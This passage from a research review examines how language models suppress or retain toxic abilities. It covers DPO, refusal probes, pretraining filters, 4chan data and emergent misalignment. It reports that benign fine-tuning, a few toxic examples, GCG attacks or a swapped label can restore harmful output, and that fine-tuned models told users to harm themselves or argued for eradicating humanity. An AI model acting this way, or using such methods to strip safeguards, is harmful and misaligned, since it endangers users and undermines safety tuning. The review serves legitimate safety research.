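Yang and colleagues selected the four groups for their patch by looking at which neurons had moved in the helpful direction, so its success is weak evidence. Copying the helpful half of the changes and leaving out the unhelpful half ought to work, and in GPT-2 and Mistral it works better than DPO itself. A second experiment avoids this circularity and shows that tiny changes spread over many neurons are enough to match DPO's effect. Without using the tuned model, they changed the activations of 55%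 of neurons by 1% each, up or down according to the direction of the value vector. Toxicity fell at least as far as it had with DPO in all four models, although the text matched real Wikipedia continuations somewhat less well.

Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful abilities from pretraining are "merely thinly masked", and that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might expose them. That would fit the rise in toxicity after training on Dolly, which nobody designed to target toxic neurons. But they infer this from how small and scattered the changes are, and didn't measure how much disturbance is needed to expose these abilities. They also treat toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another, so the neurons no longer fell cleanly into the four groups.

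### Recognising harm and refusing

Both DPO studies trained base models for one narrow purpose. The companies' chat models also learn to refuse requests. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 such models with their base models. The models come from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and have 1 to 27 billion parameters.

At each attention and MLP block, the researchers measured how well a probe on the block's output could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also measured how far the output moved the model towards words typical of a refusal and away from words typical of compliance, and how much larger this shift was for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

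Weng and colleagues found that probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and post-training did not make this systematically easier. But the MLP blocks' push towards refusal became stronger after post-training in all 18 pairs of base and chat models, and it moved towards the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the push in the base models and 64% in the chat models. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because only the chat models received their prompts in a chat format. When the researchers repeated it with identical input for six pairs, the MLP push was still stronger after tuning in all six.

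On this evidence, a base model learns to recognize harmful requests during pretraining, and safety tuning mainly teaches it to refuse them. If so, later training could weaken the refusals without affecting the model's recognition of harm.

### Frozen probes in 138 fine-tuned models

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale than earlier work. They fine-tuned eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, separately on five harmless datasets: Dolly, Alpaca, and sets of programming tasks, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which gave 120 models trained with LoRA, each on just 1,600 examples. They also retrained all the weights of two of the eight models on three of the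 datasets, which added 18 more.

In 84 of the 138 models, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Almost all of these models had trained on Dolly, Alpaca or the programming tasks. The medical questions never had this effect, and the mathematics problems had it in only one of the eight models. By contrast, earlier work cited by Fraser and colleagues found mathematics to be among the most damaging kinds of data. The largest LoRA effect was in Ministral-8B, where one run on programming tasks raised compliance from 24.3% to 91.7%.

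The model could hardly have relearned the knowledge needed for harmful answers from 1,600 programming exercises, so it must have kept much of that knowledge after safety tuning. The quality of the harmful answers is less clear, because Cao and colleagues cut them off after 128 tokens and counted partial attempts as compliance.

For the probes, they used 1,440 requests, half of them harmful, and held out 40% for testing. They read the residual stream at the last token of the user's request, where the model has processed the whole request, and at the last token before the answer, where it computes the answer's first word. Between the request and the answer, the chat format adds a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the second reading is taken at the last of these.

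They trained the probes on the original chat model, then applied them without retraining to its fine-tuned versions. A probe used this way can succeed only if the information is still present in its old form, whereas a new probe trained on each version could also find information that had moved or changed form.

At the end of the request, the frozen probes worked as well as before, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in all 138 models, including the Ministral model that complied with nine in ten harmful requests. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

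AUROC can stay near 1 even when the scores of two groups move much closer together, so Cao and colleagues also measured the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread within each group. The table gives this separation as a fraction of its value in the original chat model. Each figure is a median.

| Probe | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | Before answer, refusal weakened | Before answer, refusal kept |
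|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, retrained on each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, frozen, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Length of the request, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

In the models that now refused less, the separation between harmful and harmless requests just before the answer fell to 0.38 of its original value. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which had stayed in place. The original probe's threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this position, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The two groups still hardly overlapped, with an AUROC of at least 0.981.

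Some of the change at this position is unrelated to harm. Fine-tuning teaches a model how to begin its answers, and a probe that distinguishes long requests from short ones also got worse there (last row). But the loss for harmfulness followed refusal much more closely. The more compliance had risen, the less separation remained between harmful and harmless requests, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 models. The pattern also held for single requests. On a scale where the original model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the requests that a fine-tuned model refused had a median of 0.62, and those it complied with had a median of 0.39.

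Earlier researchers had traced refusal in chat models to a direction in the residual stream just before the answer. The separation along that direction fell to 0.43 where refusal had weakened and to 0.88 where it hadn't. The separation did not fall along a similar direction for harmfulness at the end of the request.

These results are evidence against the explanation that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals by removing the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests. Together with Weng and colleagues' comparison, they suggest that safety tuning links the detection of harm to refusal, and that harmless fine-tuning can damage this link while leaving detection intact.

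That is still partly conjecture, because a model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. For example, a probe could read the length of a request, which presumably has little to do with whether the model refuses. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and the drift before the answer might accompany weaker refusal without causing it.

The near-perfect scores at the end of the request are also partly due to the choice of test data. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe can detect differences in style. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.96 on ordinary harmless requests. Fine-tuning reduced the separation on these requests to 0.84 of its original value.

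The evidence on hostile text is indirect. The harmful requests in these studies come from general safety tests and include robbing a bank and stealing personal data. Models might handle requests for insults or threats differently, since OpenAI, for one, permits some of them. Recognising a harmful request also takes a different ability from writing abuse, so a probe that still detects such requests does not show that the model can still write a convincing threat. Lee and colleagues' reversal experiment is more direct evidence of that ability, but it used much older models.

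### Trying to erase toxicity

If ordinary tuning only suppresses abuse, a method that erased it should be harder to undo. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, call current methods "output suppressors" and propose an alternative, REPO. It uses the same kind of data as DPO, a clean and a toxic continuation of each prompt. REPO trains a small classifier to predict, from the model's last layer at every token, which continuation the token came from, while training the model to make the classifier fail. A second part of the loss keeps the model's predictions on clean text close to the original ones.

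Sepahvand and colleagues then briefly retrained the detoxified models, either on ten of the toxic examples or on 1,000 of the clean ones. The table shows average toxicity on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model and method | Original | After detoxification | After 10 toxic examples | After 1,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 |
| GPT-2 medium, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 |
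| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Gemma-2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 |

In GPT-2, ten toxic examples restored 46% of the toxicity that DPO had removed. REPO held up better, but the same ten examples still restored 29%. Clean examples had almost no effect on the REPO models. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model this much about abuse, which suggests that the ability was still there after tuning.

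REPO's biggest advantage was against adversarial prompts, which an automated search had designed to bring the toxicity back. With these prompts, GPT-2's toxicity score was 0.660 after DPO, higher than the original model's, and 0.208 after REPO. But when Sepahvand and colleagues cancelled the average shift that detoxification had introduced into GPT-2's activations, toxicity rose to almost the same level with REPO (0.308) as with DPO (0.315). So at least in GPT-2, part of REPO's effect also comes from a shift that can be removed. In Gemma, the same test barely changed the REPO score.

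Changing a model's internal states does not guarantee erasure either. Circuit breakers, another method of this kind, lowered GPT-2's toxicity to 0.332, but ten toxic examples then raised it to 0.678, well above the original level.

A method can also lower a model's toxicity score by breaking the model. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) examines methods that rewrite selected parts of a model, and describes cases of "pseudo-detoxification", in which the output degenerates into repetition, so it contains nothing for a safety classifier to flag. REPO seems to avoid this problem. The smallest GPT-2 predicted Wikipedia text about as well after REPO as before, and Gemma-2B's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam rose slightly, from 41.8% to 42.2%.

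Those checks don't test whether the model can still tell toxic text from clean text, which it would need to do to spot abuse for a moderator. REPO seems most likely to damage this ability because it trains the model to make the two look alike in its last layer.

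## Pretraining experiments: leaving hostile text in or filtering it out

If later tuning mostly suppresses abuse, a developer might prefer to keep abusive text out of pretraining so there is less to suppress. As with REPO, the worry is that a model that has seen little abuse may be bad at recognising it. Researchers can test this directly by training models from scratch on different data and comparing them. This is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models.

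### What filtering costs

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections from two public text collections. One collection was C4, a set of English web pages from 2019. They scored its documents for toxicity with Perspective, removed everything above a threshold, trained a model on the rest, and repeated this with stricter thresholds. They also trained a model after removing the *least* toxic documents, which they called an inverse filter.

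They measured toxic output with RealToxicityPrompts. To measure detection, they fine-tuned the model on labelled examples of offensive text and calculated its AUROC on four test sets. They also fine-tuned it to answer questions and tested it on questions from many fields. The toxicity columns below give the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Documents removed from C4 | Text left | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Detection (mean AUROC) | Change in question answering |
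|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| least toxic | 92% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 0.901 | +1.7% |
| none | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0.889 | 0 |
| score above 0.9 | 95% | 81.1% | 40.3% | 0.881 | −0.7% |
| score above 0.5 | 76% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 0.873 | −2.0% |
| score above 0.3 | 61% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 0.843 | −2.7% |

The strictest filter more than halved the risk of a toxic continuation on non-toxic prompts, but it made the model worse at detecting abuse and answering questions. The model trained with the inverse filter was the best at detecting abuse but also wrote the most of it. A developer who looks only at the base model therefore has to choose between less toxic output and better abuse detection.

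Most of the loss in detection comes from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The strictest filter lowered AUROC from 0.842 to 0.756 on DynaHate's fourth round of examples, but only from 0.911 to 0.902 on ToxiGen. These losses remained after fine-tuning on labelled examples, so a good training set for moderation may not fully make up for what a model missed in pretraining.

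The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Longpre and colleagues could run most of their experiments only once. Their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on one of the detection tests, which is more than the average effect of removing all text scoring above 0.5.

Their advice was to put detection first when choosing pretraining data, because developers already had other ways to reduce toxic output after pretraining.

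### Less toxic text or just less text

The strictest filter removed 39% of C4, and Longpre and colleagues concede that the loss in question answering may come from having less data. Other results suggest that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. Removing the least toxic 8% of the text raised the score by 1.7%, while removing the most toxic 5% lowered it by 0.7%. A separate filter for writing quality removed 54% of C4 and still raised the score by 0.7%.

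However, C4 documents with high toxicity scores are also about 2.5 times as long as the average document, and a quality classifier rates them higher than documents with low toxicity scores. Books are probably part of the reason. In the Pile, the other text collection, books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source, but also high quality scores. A toxicity filter can therefore remove a good deal of well-written prose, which may explain why question answering got worse.

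In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA kept the amount of data constant by replacing what they filtered out. They cut their corpus into pieces of 2,000 tokens, removed the 4.1% with a Perspective score of 0.5 or more, and added the same number of non-toxic pieces. On average, the filtered models were 2.5% better at detecting offensive text than unfiltered ones. In a separate comparison, they removed 2.5% of whole documents without replacing them, and detection got 8% worse.

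These results appear to contradict Longpre and colleagues, since a model trained on less toxic text got better at detecting it. But losing 2.5% of the documents seems too small a change to make detection 8% worse through size alone, so some of the difference is probably noise. Prabhumoye and colleagues also tested detection by putting 32 labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, which may be less reliable for models this small (357 million and 1.3 billion parameters). Their filter also removed a far smaller share of the data than the earlier study's, which cut 24% of C4 at the same threshold of 0.5.

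The most careful control for dataset size comes from much smaller models. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used a corpus of 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard and read. It includes speech to children, subtitles and children's books, but classifiers labelled 3.39% of its sentences toxic or hateful, and most of the 200 the researchers checked were. They trained one model without the flagged sentences and another without an equal number of non-toxic ones.

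Both models did slightly worse than the original on tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. The drop was about the same for both, so it came from the smaller corpus. Only removing toxic sentences greatly reduced the model's preference for stereotyped sentences over anti-stereotyped ones.

This is good evidence that a developer with plenty of spare text could filter out toxic sentences with little loss of general ability. It is weaker evidence about the original dilemma, because the models are relatives of BERT, an older design that mainly fills in missing words, and Trhlik and colleagues measured neither toxic output nor the detection of abuse. If abusive text teaches a model something about abuse that other text doesn't, a model trained on clean replacement text won't learn it.

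### Why more toxic text might help

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should judge pretraining data by how the model behaves after tuning, because fewer people were using base models without it. They started from Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO bypasses a model's toxic neurons without removing them. If tuning doesn't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, they reasoned, it may be better to strengthen that knowledge first, so that the model represents more clearly what it should avoid.

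Their explanation is geometric. A model seems to represent many concepts as directions in its activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If the direction for toxicity partly overlaps with the one for medicine, pushing the model away from toxicity will also disturb what it writes about medicine.

Li and colleagues measure the overlap with a quantity they call *entanglement*. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1, then its entanglement is

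$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

This is the largest overlap between concept $i$ and any other concept. It is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it points the same way as another direction or exactly the opposite way.

A result in geometry called the Welch bound limits how well $N$ directions can avoid one another in $M$ dimensions, when $N$ is larger than $M$:

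$$\max_i \mathcal{E}_i \geq \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

For three directions in a plane, the bound is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, and three directions 120 degrees apart achieve it. Li and colleagues have 12 directions in four dimensions and correctly give the bound as $\sqrt{8/44} = 0.43$, although no arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions gets below 0.5. The bound applies to the most entangled concept, so another concept can have a direction almost to itself if the other directions are close together.

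They tested whether rare concepts are the most entangled by training tiny models with four-dimensional activations. The training text came from three artificial sources, each with four possible sequences, which gave the models 12 features to represent. They varied how much text one source contributed and trained ten models for each amount. When that source was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As it became more common, their entanglement fell toward the average for the other features, about 0.8.

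An average of 0.8 is far above the theoretical minimum, so the Welch bound doesn't explain much of what these models did. A feature's entanglement depended on how often that feature appeared in training. If real models behave the same way, one trained on carefully cleaned text may have no clear direction for toxicity, because its training data contained too little toxic text.

### Models trained on 4chan posts

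Li and colleagues then pretrained larger models, using the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Their clean text came from C4 and their toxic text from the archive of 4chan's /pol/ board. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added enough 4chan posts to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

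The added posts did little harm to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Guessing would give 25%, so all of these models scored only a little above chance. The average over eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%. The ability to classify ToxiGen statements as toxic or not kept improving as the share of 4chan text rose, which agrees with Longpre and colleagues' results.

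The researchers trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, to distinguish toxic ToxiGen statements from benign ones. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none (95% confidence interval: 0.67 to 1.18). More heads also had especially accurate probes, which matters because the steering method changes only the heads with the most accurate probes.

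They also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic items for the clean model and 11 for the other, though the count depends on which words one considers toxic.

These results show that the larger models represent toxicity more clearly when they have seen more of it, but not that the toxicity direction is less entangled. A probe can become more accurate while the direction it finds still overlaps with many others. Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in these models, and they note that the number of features is hard to estimate outside a toy experiment.

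### Steering, fine-tuning and DPO

The steering method, inference-time intervention, needs no retraining. It finds the attention heads whose activations best separate toxic from benign text, then shifts those activations in the non-toxic direction while the model generates text. Li and colleagues always steered 30 heads and tried three steering strengths.

Stronger steering also damages the model's ordinary predictions, so the experiments measured language loss on web text. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the loss rises by 0.28, the model gives the correct token about 24% less probability on a typical prediction. The toxicity scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and come from Perspective's ratings of how the model continued 3,000 prompts from each test set.

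| Pretraining data | Steering | Language loss | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 2.60 | 41.4 | 31.2 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 2.62 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Clean | weak | 2.63 | 36.3 | 24.8 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 2.65 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Clean | medium | 2.72 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 2.85 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Clean | strong | 2.88 | 19.8 | 13.3 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 3.23 | 2.6 | 7.1 |

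Without steering, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model on both tests, as expected. With weak steering, it becomes the less toxic of the two at almost the same language loss, scoring 16.3 on ToxiGen compared with the clean model's 36.3.

At a loss of around 2.85, the 4chan model with medium steering still scores far better than the strongly steered clean model on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The steering method may work better on ToxiGen because Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen statements, and the steering directions probably came from those probes. The 4chan data may also help more on ToxiGen because the test covers hatred of minority groups, which is common on /pol/.

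Strong steering of the 4chan model produces the lowest toxicity scores in the table, but it also raises the model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the model gives the correct token about 46% less probability. The toxicity scores may be low partly because the model writes lower-quality text.

Prompting, a simpler method, also worked better on the 4chan model than on the clean model. When Li and colleagues told the models in the prompt to be respectful, the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 46.1 to 24.8, while the clean model's barely changed, from 31.2 to 31.0.

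They then tried training methods that companies use. They fine-tuned the models on example requests and answers, and separately used DPO with a general-purpose preference dataset.

| Method | 4chan share | Language loss | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 2.68 | 39.3 | 28.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10% | 2.71 | 37.6 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 0% | 2.71 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
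| DPO | 10% | 2.73 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| DPO | 20% | 2.75 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model is only slightly less toxic than the clean one. After DPO it is much less toxic, and its score on RealToxicityPrompts is less than half the clean model's. This is arguably stronger evidence for Li and colleagues' case than the steering results, because it doesn't depend on probes trained on one of the test sets and the two models have nearly the same language loss.

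Their test of deliberate attacks is less convincing. They used an automated method called GCG to search for prompts that would make the models produce harmful output. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. This difference of 15 requests could be chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models.

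### How far the 4chan result goes

Li and colleagues' evidence is a good reason to run larger experiments, but it doesn't support their claim of a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data out of pretraining.

All the models have about a billion parameters and were trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens. Li and colleagues say that 10% is the best share of toxic text only at this scale, and that practitioners should find their own. Above 10%, steered models became more toxic again. Li and colleagues' explanation doesn't predict this, because the models kept getting better at recognising toxicity up to 25%.

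The models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, from 20.1 billion tokens for the clean model to 25.7 billion at the highest share. Li and colleagues chose this design so that every model would have the same amount of clean data. For MMLU, they also compared versions trained on the same number of tokens, but they report no such comparison for toxicity after steering or DPO. Extra training seems unlikely to explain a drop in score from 29.7 to 13.0, but could explain some of the smaller differences.

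A bigger problem is that 4chan posts differ from C4 in much more than toxicity. They are short, informal replies from a single website with its own slang, and a model could learn to recognise that style. DPO on polite answers might then push the model away from the whole style, including most of the abuse. In an ordinary web corpus, toxic passages are scattered among novels, news reports and comment sections, so DPO might not suppress them in the same way. Adding the same amount of text from a more polite forum would have helped to separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of style.

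Li and colleagues also treat the 4chan text as almost completely toxic, but Papasavva and colleagues found that only 37% of the posts are toxic. By that measure, which misses some coded abuse, a training set with 10% 4chan text is about 4% toxic. That is close to the 4.1% that Prabhumoye and colleagues found in an ordinary corpus of web pages and books, so the practical lesson may be more to filter less than to add 4chan text.

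The most important missing safety test is how long the improvement lasts. The developer applies steering while the model runs, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out, and without it the 4chan model is the more toxic one. DPO changes the weights, but later training can undo some of its effect, as Sepahvand and colleagues showed with ten toxic examples. Such training might bring back more toxic behavior in a model with a strong representation of abuse. Li and colleagues' result therefore applies more directly to a model that stays on a company's own servers than to one whose weights anyone can retrain.

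### Labelling toxic text

Prabhumoye and colleagues kept toxic text in the corpus but labelled it, and they tested two kinds of label. MEDA puts a rough toxicity score at the start of a piece of text, 0.5 for toxic and 0.1 for clean. INST instead puts a sentence there, such as one stating that what follows is a non-toxic post. They labelled 90% of the toxic pieces. For INST they also labelled 90% of the cleanest ones, which left about 65% of the corpus unchanged. When generating text with the trained model, the developer puts the non-toxic label before the prompt.

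Averaged over four models, INST reduced the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic by 61%, MEDA reduced it by 54%, and filtering with replacement reduced it by 17%. Accuracy on standard language tests stayed about the same, and detection of offensive text improved by a little over 1%. In a larger model with 8.3 billion parameters, INST reduced the probability of a toxic continuation by the same measure by 69.5%, and filtering reduced it by 19.6%.

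Nearly all of the benefit depends on using the label when the model generates text. Without it, the reduction with INST was 54 percentage points smaller. The models had learned to distinguish two kinds of text and produce whichever one the label specified, but they hadn't become much less likely to write abuse without it. Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that a user could request toxic text by supplying the other label. This would help a novelist who needs lines for a bully, provided the novelist can choose the label.

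Labelling toxic text and adding 4chan posts are based on the same idea, that a model needs to see toxic text and be able to distinguish it from other text. But the two studies got different results for labelling. When Li and colleagues tried INST as a comparison, the score on ToxiGen fell from 41.4 to 19.0, but on RealToxicityPrompts, where Prabhumoye and colleagues had reported large reductions, it fell only from 31.2 to 30.1.

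The choice of corpus could explain this. Li and colleagues don't say which text they labelled. If they labelled only C4, the model would have seen few examples labelled toxic. The studies also summarise toxicity differently, and a method can make the occasional very toxic continuation rarer without changing average toxicity much.

### Rewriting or penalising toxic text

Another possibility is to rewrite toxic passages so that the model still learns whatever else they contain. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, propose a method called HSPD. A language model receives an instruction to rewrite a toxic text. At each token, the method compares its predictions with those of a small model that Shao and colleagues trained on hate speech, and lowers the scores of the words that the hateful model favours most. The method produces several rewrites $y$ of the original text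 $a$ and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,(1 - t(y)) + (1-\lambda)\, s(a, y)$$

where $t$ is a toxicity score, $s$ measures similarity in meaning, and $\lambda$ sets how much each one counts.

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on a rewritten hate-speech collection. The probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.42 to 0.18. Because the model had already been pretrained, the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer rewrote the pretraining corpus. The two parts of the formula, harmlessness and closeness in meaning, also conflict for much hate speech. For example, a harmless rewrite of a sentence that calls a group subhuman can't stay close to its meaning.

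Trhlik and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B, a large chat model, rewrite the toxic sentences in their small corpus, dropped the 0.42% of sentences that it couldn't make acceptable, and pretrained a model on the result. This model did slightly better on language tests than the original, but its stereotyping fell surprisingly little, and much less than when they removed the toxic sentences. They suspect that the rewrites introduced some of the chat model's biases. The two results are compatible, because Shao and colleagues measured toxic output and Trhlik and colleagues measured stereotypes. Rewriting could remove the insults from a text but keep its assumptions about women or immigrants.

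Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, have the opposite aim from Li and colleagues. They want a model that never develops a representation of toxicity. They first estimated how much each training document had contributed to a small model's toxic output, then removed those that contributed most and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%, and removing half lowered it by only 33% and clearly harmed the model's fluency.

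They had more success when they left the toxic tokens in the corpus and changed the training loss. If $T$ is the set of toxic tokens in a document $x$, the new loss is

$$-\sum_{j \notin T} \log p(x_j) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p(x_j)$$

where $p(x_j)$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$ after reading the ones before it. The first sum is the usual loss, which rewards the model for predicting the text. The second has the opposite sign, so it penalises the model for predicting a toxic token. They applied the penalty to about 2% of the tokens. Coalson and colleagues report up to ten times less toxicity than in models without any safety measures, and up to three times less than with existing methods such as DPO. They say that the models contain no toxic directions of the kind found in other models, and that attacks are less effective against them.

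If that holds for larger models, it would be closer to erasure than anything DPO achieves. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model without a clear representation of toxicity may also be worse at identifying it. That could be a serious fault in a moderation tool, though it would hardly matter in a customer service bot.

### Unfiltered text and more computing power

A study of other kinds of filter suggests that, for general ability, large models may do best if developers leave everything in, rather than acting on bad text as all these methods do. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on small random samples of Common Crawl, the web archive from which C4 also comes, and on versions of those samples that had passed through standard filters for language, repetition and quality. The strictest version kept 2.1% of the text.

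With little computing power, the filtered versions were better, but once models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss, even on clean educational text. The unfiltered sample never gave the lowest loss for a model with 15 million parameters. The larger models also benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

The computing power needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows quickly with the size of the dataset. For a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate the threshold at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the estimate could be far off.

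Mohri and colleagues' study doesn't settle whether to filter toxic text, because it covers no toxicity filters and no tuning after pretraining. They mention Li and colleagues' result but don't test it. A lower loss also doesn't mean a model produces less abuse. Longpre and colleagues' unfiltered model answered questions better than their strictly filtered ones but was also more toxic.

An exception might apply to hostile text. Mohri and colleagues expect text to harm a model when it looks just like good text but continues wrongly, such as a sentence that names Copenhagen as the capital of France. Random strings do little harm because a large model can easily distinguish them from ordinary writing. A forum thread where a normal question gets an insult in reply may be closer to the Copenhagen example, unless the model can tell from the style that the text comes from a forum.

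Their explanation of why large models cope so well has much in common with Li and colleagues' geometry. They analyse a simple linear model that must learn several unrelated tasks but has room for only $r$ patterns. The best such model keeps the $r$ strongest patterns and loses the rest. If three patterns account for 60%, 30% and 10% of what there is to learn, a model with room for two loses the last 10%, and a model with room for three loses nothing. Since a pattern's strength depends partly on how often it appears in the data, the model tends to lose rare patterns first.

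In a small model trained on clean text, toxicity could be one of those rare patterns. Adding 4chan posts would make it common enough for the model to keep, but a larger model could have room for a clear representation of toxicity even if little of its training text is toxic. The advantage that Li and colleagues found might therefore shrink in larger models. Training models of several sizes on the same mixtures of C4 and 4chan text would show whether it does.

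## Fine-tuning experiments: how far crude or harmful training text spreads

Fine-tuning a finished chat model on a narrow set of bad examples can cause broad harmful behaviour, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security holes. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for the eradication of humanity.

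Most later experiments reuse the original test. The model answers eight open-ended prompts many times each. One is a question about what it would do as ruler of the world, and another is just a statement that the user is bored. A second model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

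Insecure code is harmful but contains no rude wording. Hostile text usually combines rude wording with an intention to hurt, and after fine-tuning either might spread to a model's other outputs. Fine-tuning on crude text with harmless content can test the effect of the wording alone.

### Swearing without hostility

A 2025 blog post, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, describes such a test on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its author had the model write about random Wikipedia topics, then had another model rewrite the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models screened the rewritten answers and removed any that insulted the reader, demeaned a group or added speculation, which left about 2,000. The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama on these and another on the original, polite answers.

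The judge was biased against profanity. When told that the user was bored, the profane model once produced a foul-mouthed but harmless description of the seed vault in Svalbard, which the judge scored 10 out of 100 for alignment. The author switched to a different judge and told it to ignore bad language, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A coarse reply that mostly asked a bored user what was boring them still scored 0.

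The author therefore read the 75 worst-rated answers by hand, and relatives checked ten of the verdicts. Only 10 of the 75 were clearly malicious, and 2 more were selfish without being malicious. (The post prints "1075", which must mean 10 of 75.) The copy trained on polite answers gave no malicious ones. The post doesn't give the total number of answers, so the count is not a misalignment rate. But the automatic judge had rated all 75 as the worst answers, so its scores were far off.

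Most of the profane model's answers sounded like a person who swears a lot. Its plans for ruling the world tended to be left-wing policies such as a global minimum wage, and one answer to the offer of a wish was a request for a body to experience the physical world. Even the malicious answers resembled ordinary human nastiness more than the insecure-code model's villainy. One answer to the wish prompt was a demand for the whereabouts of a woman who had walked out, and it described her in degrading sexual terms.

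That answer is clearly hostile, and the coarse reply to the bored user also mildly insulted them. The screening was supposed to have removed both kinds of hostility from the training data. Training on swearing therefore seems to have produced some hostility as well, probably because swearing and hostility so often occur together in the text that models learn from.

Fine-tuning may not have changed much beyond the choice of words. The author notes that released chat models also give misaligned answers without further fine-tuning if the prompt tells them to swear. Perhaps the training only made the first swear word more likely, and the rest of the answer followed from it. The author proposes testing this by giving the original model the profane model's answers up to the first swear word and seeing how it continues them.

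The evidence comes from one small model and essentially one reader, who could hardly avoid knowing which copy had written a profane answer. It is still better evidence about crude wording than the judge's scores alone.

### Harmless answers about excrement

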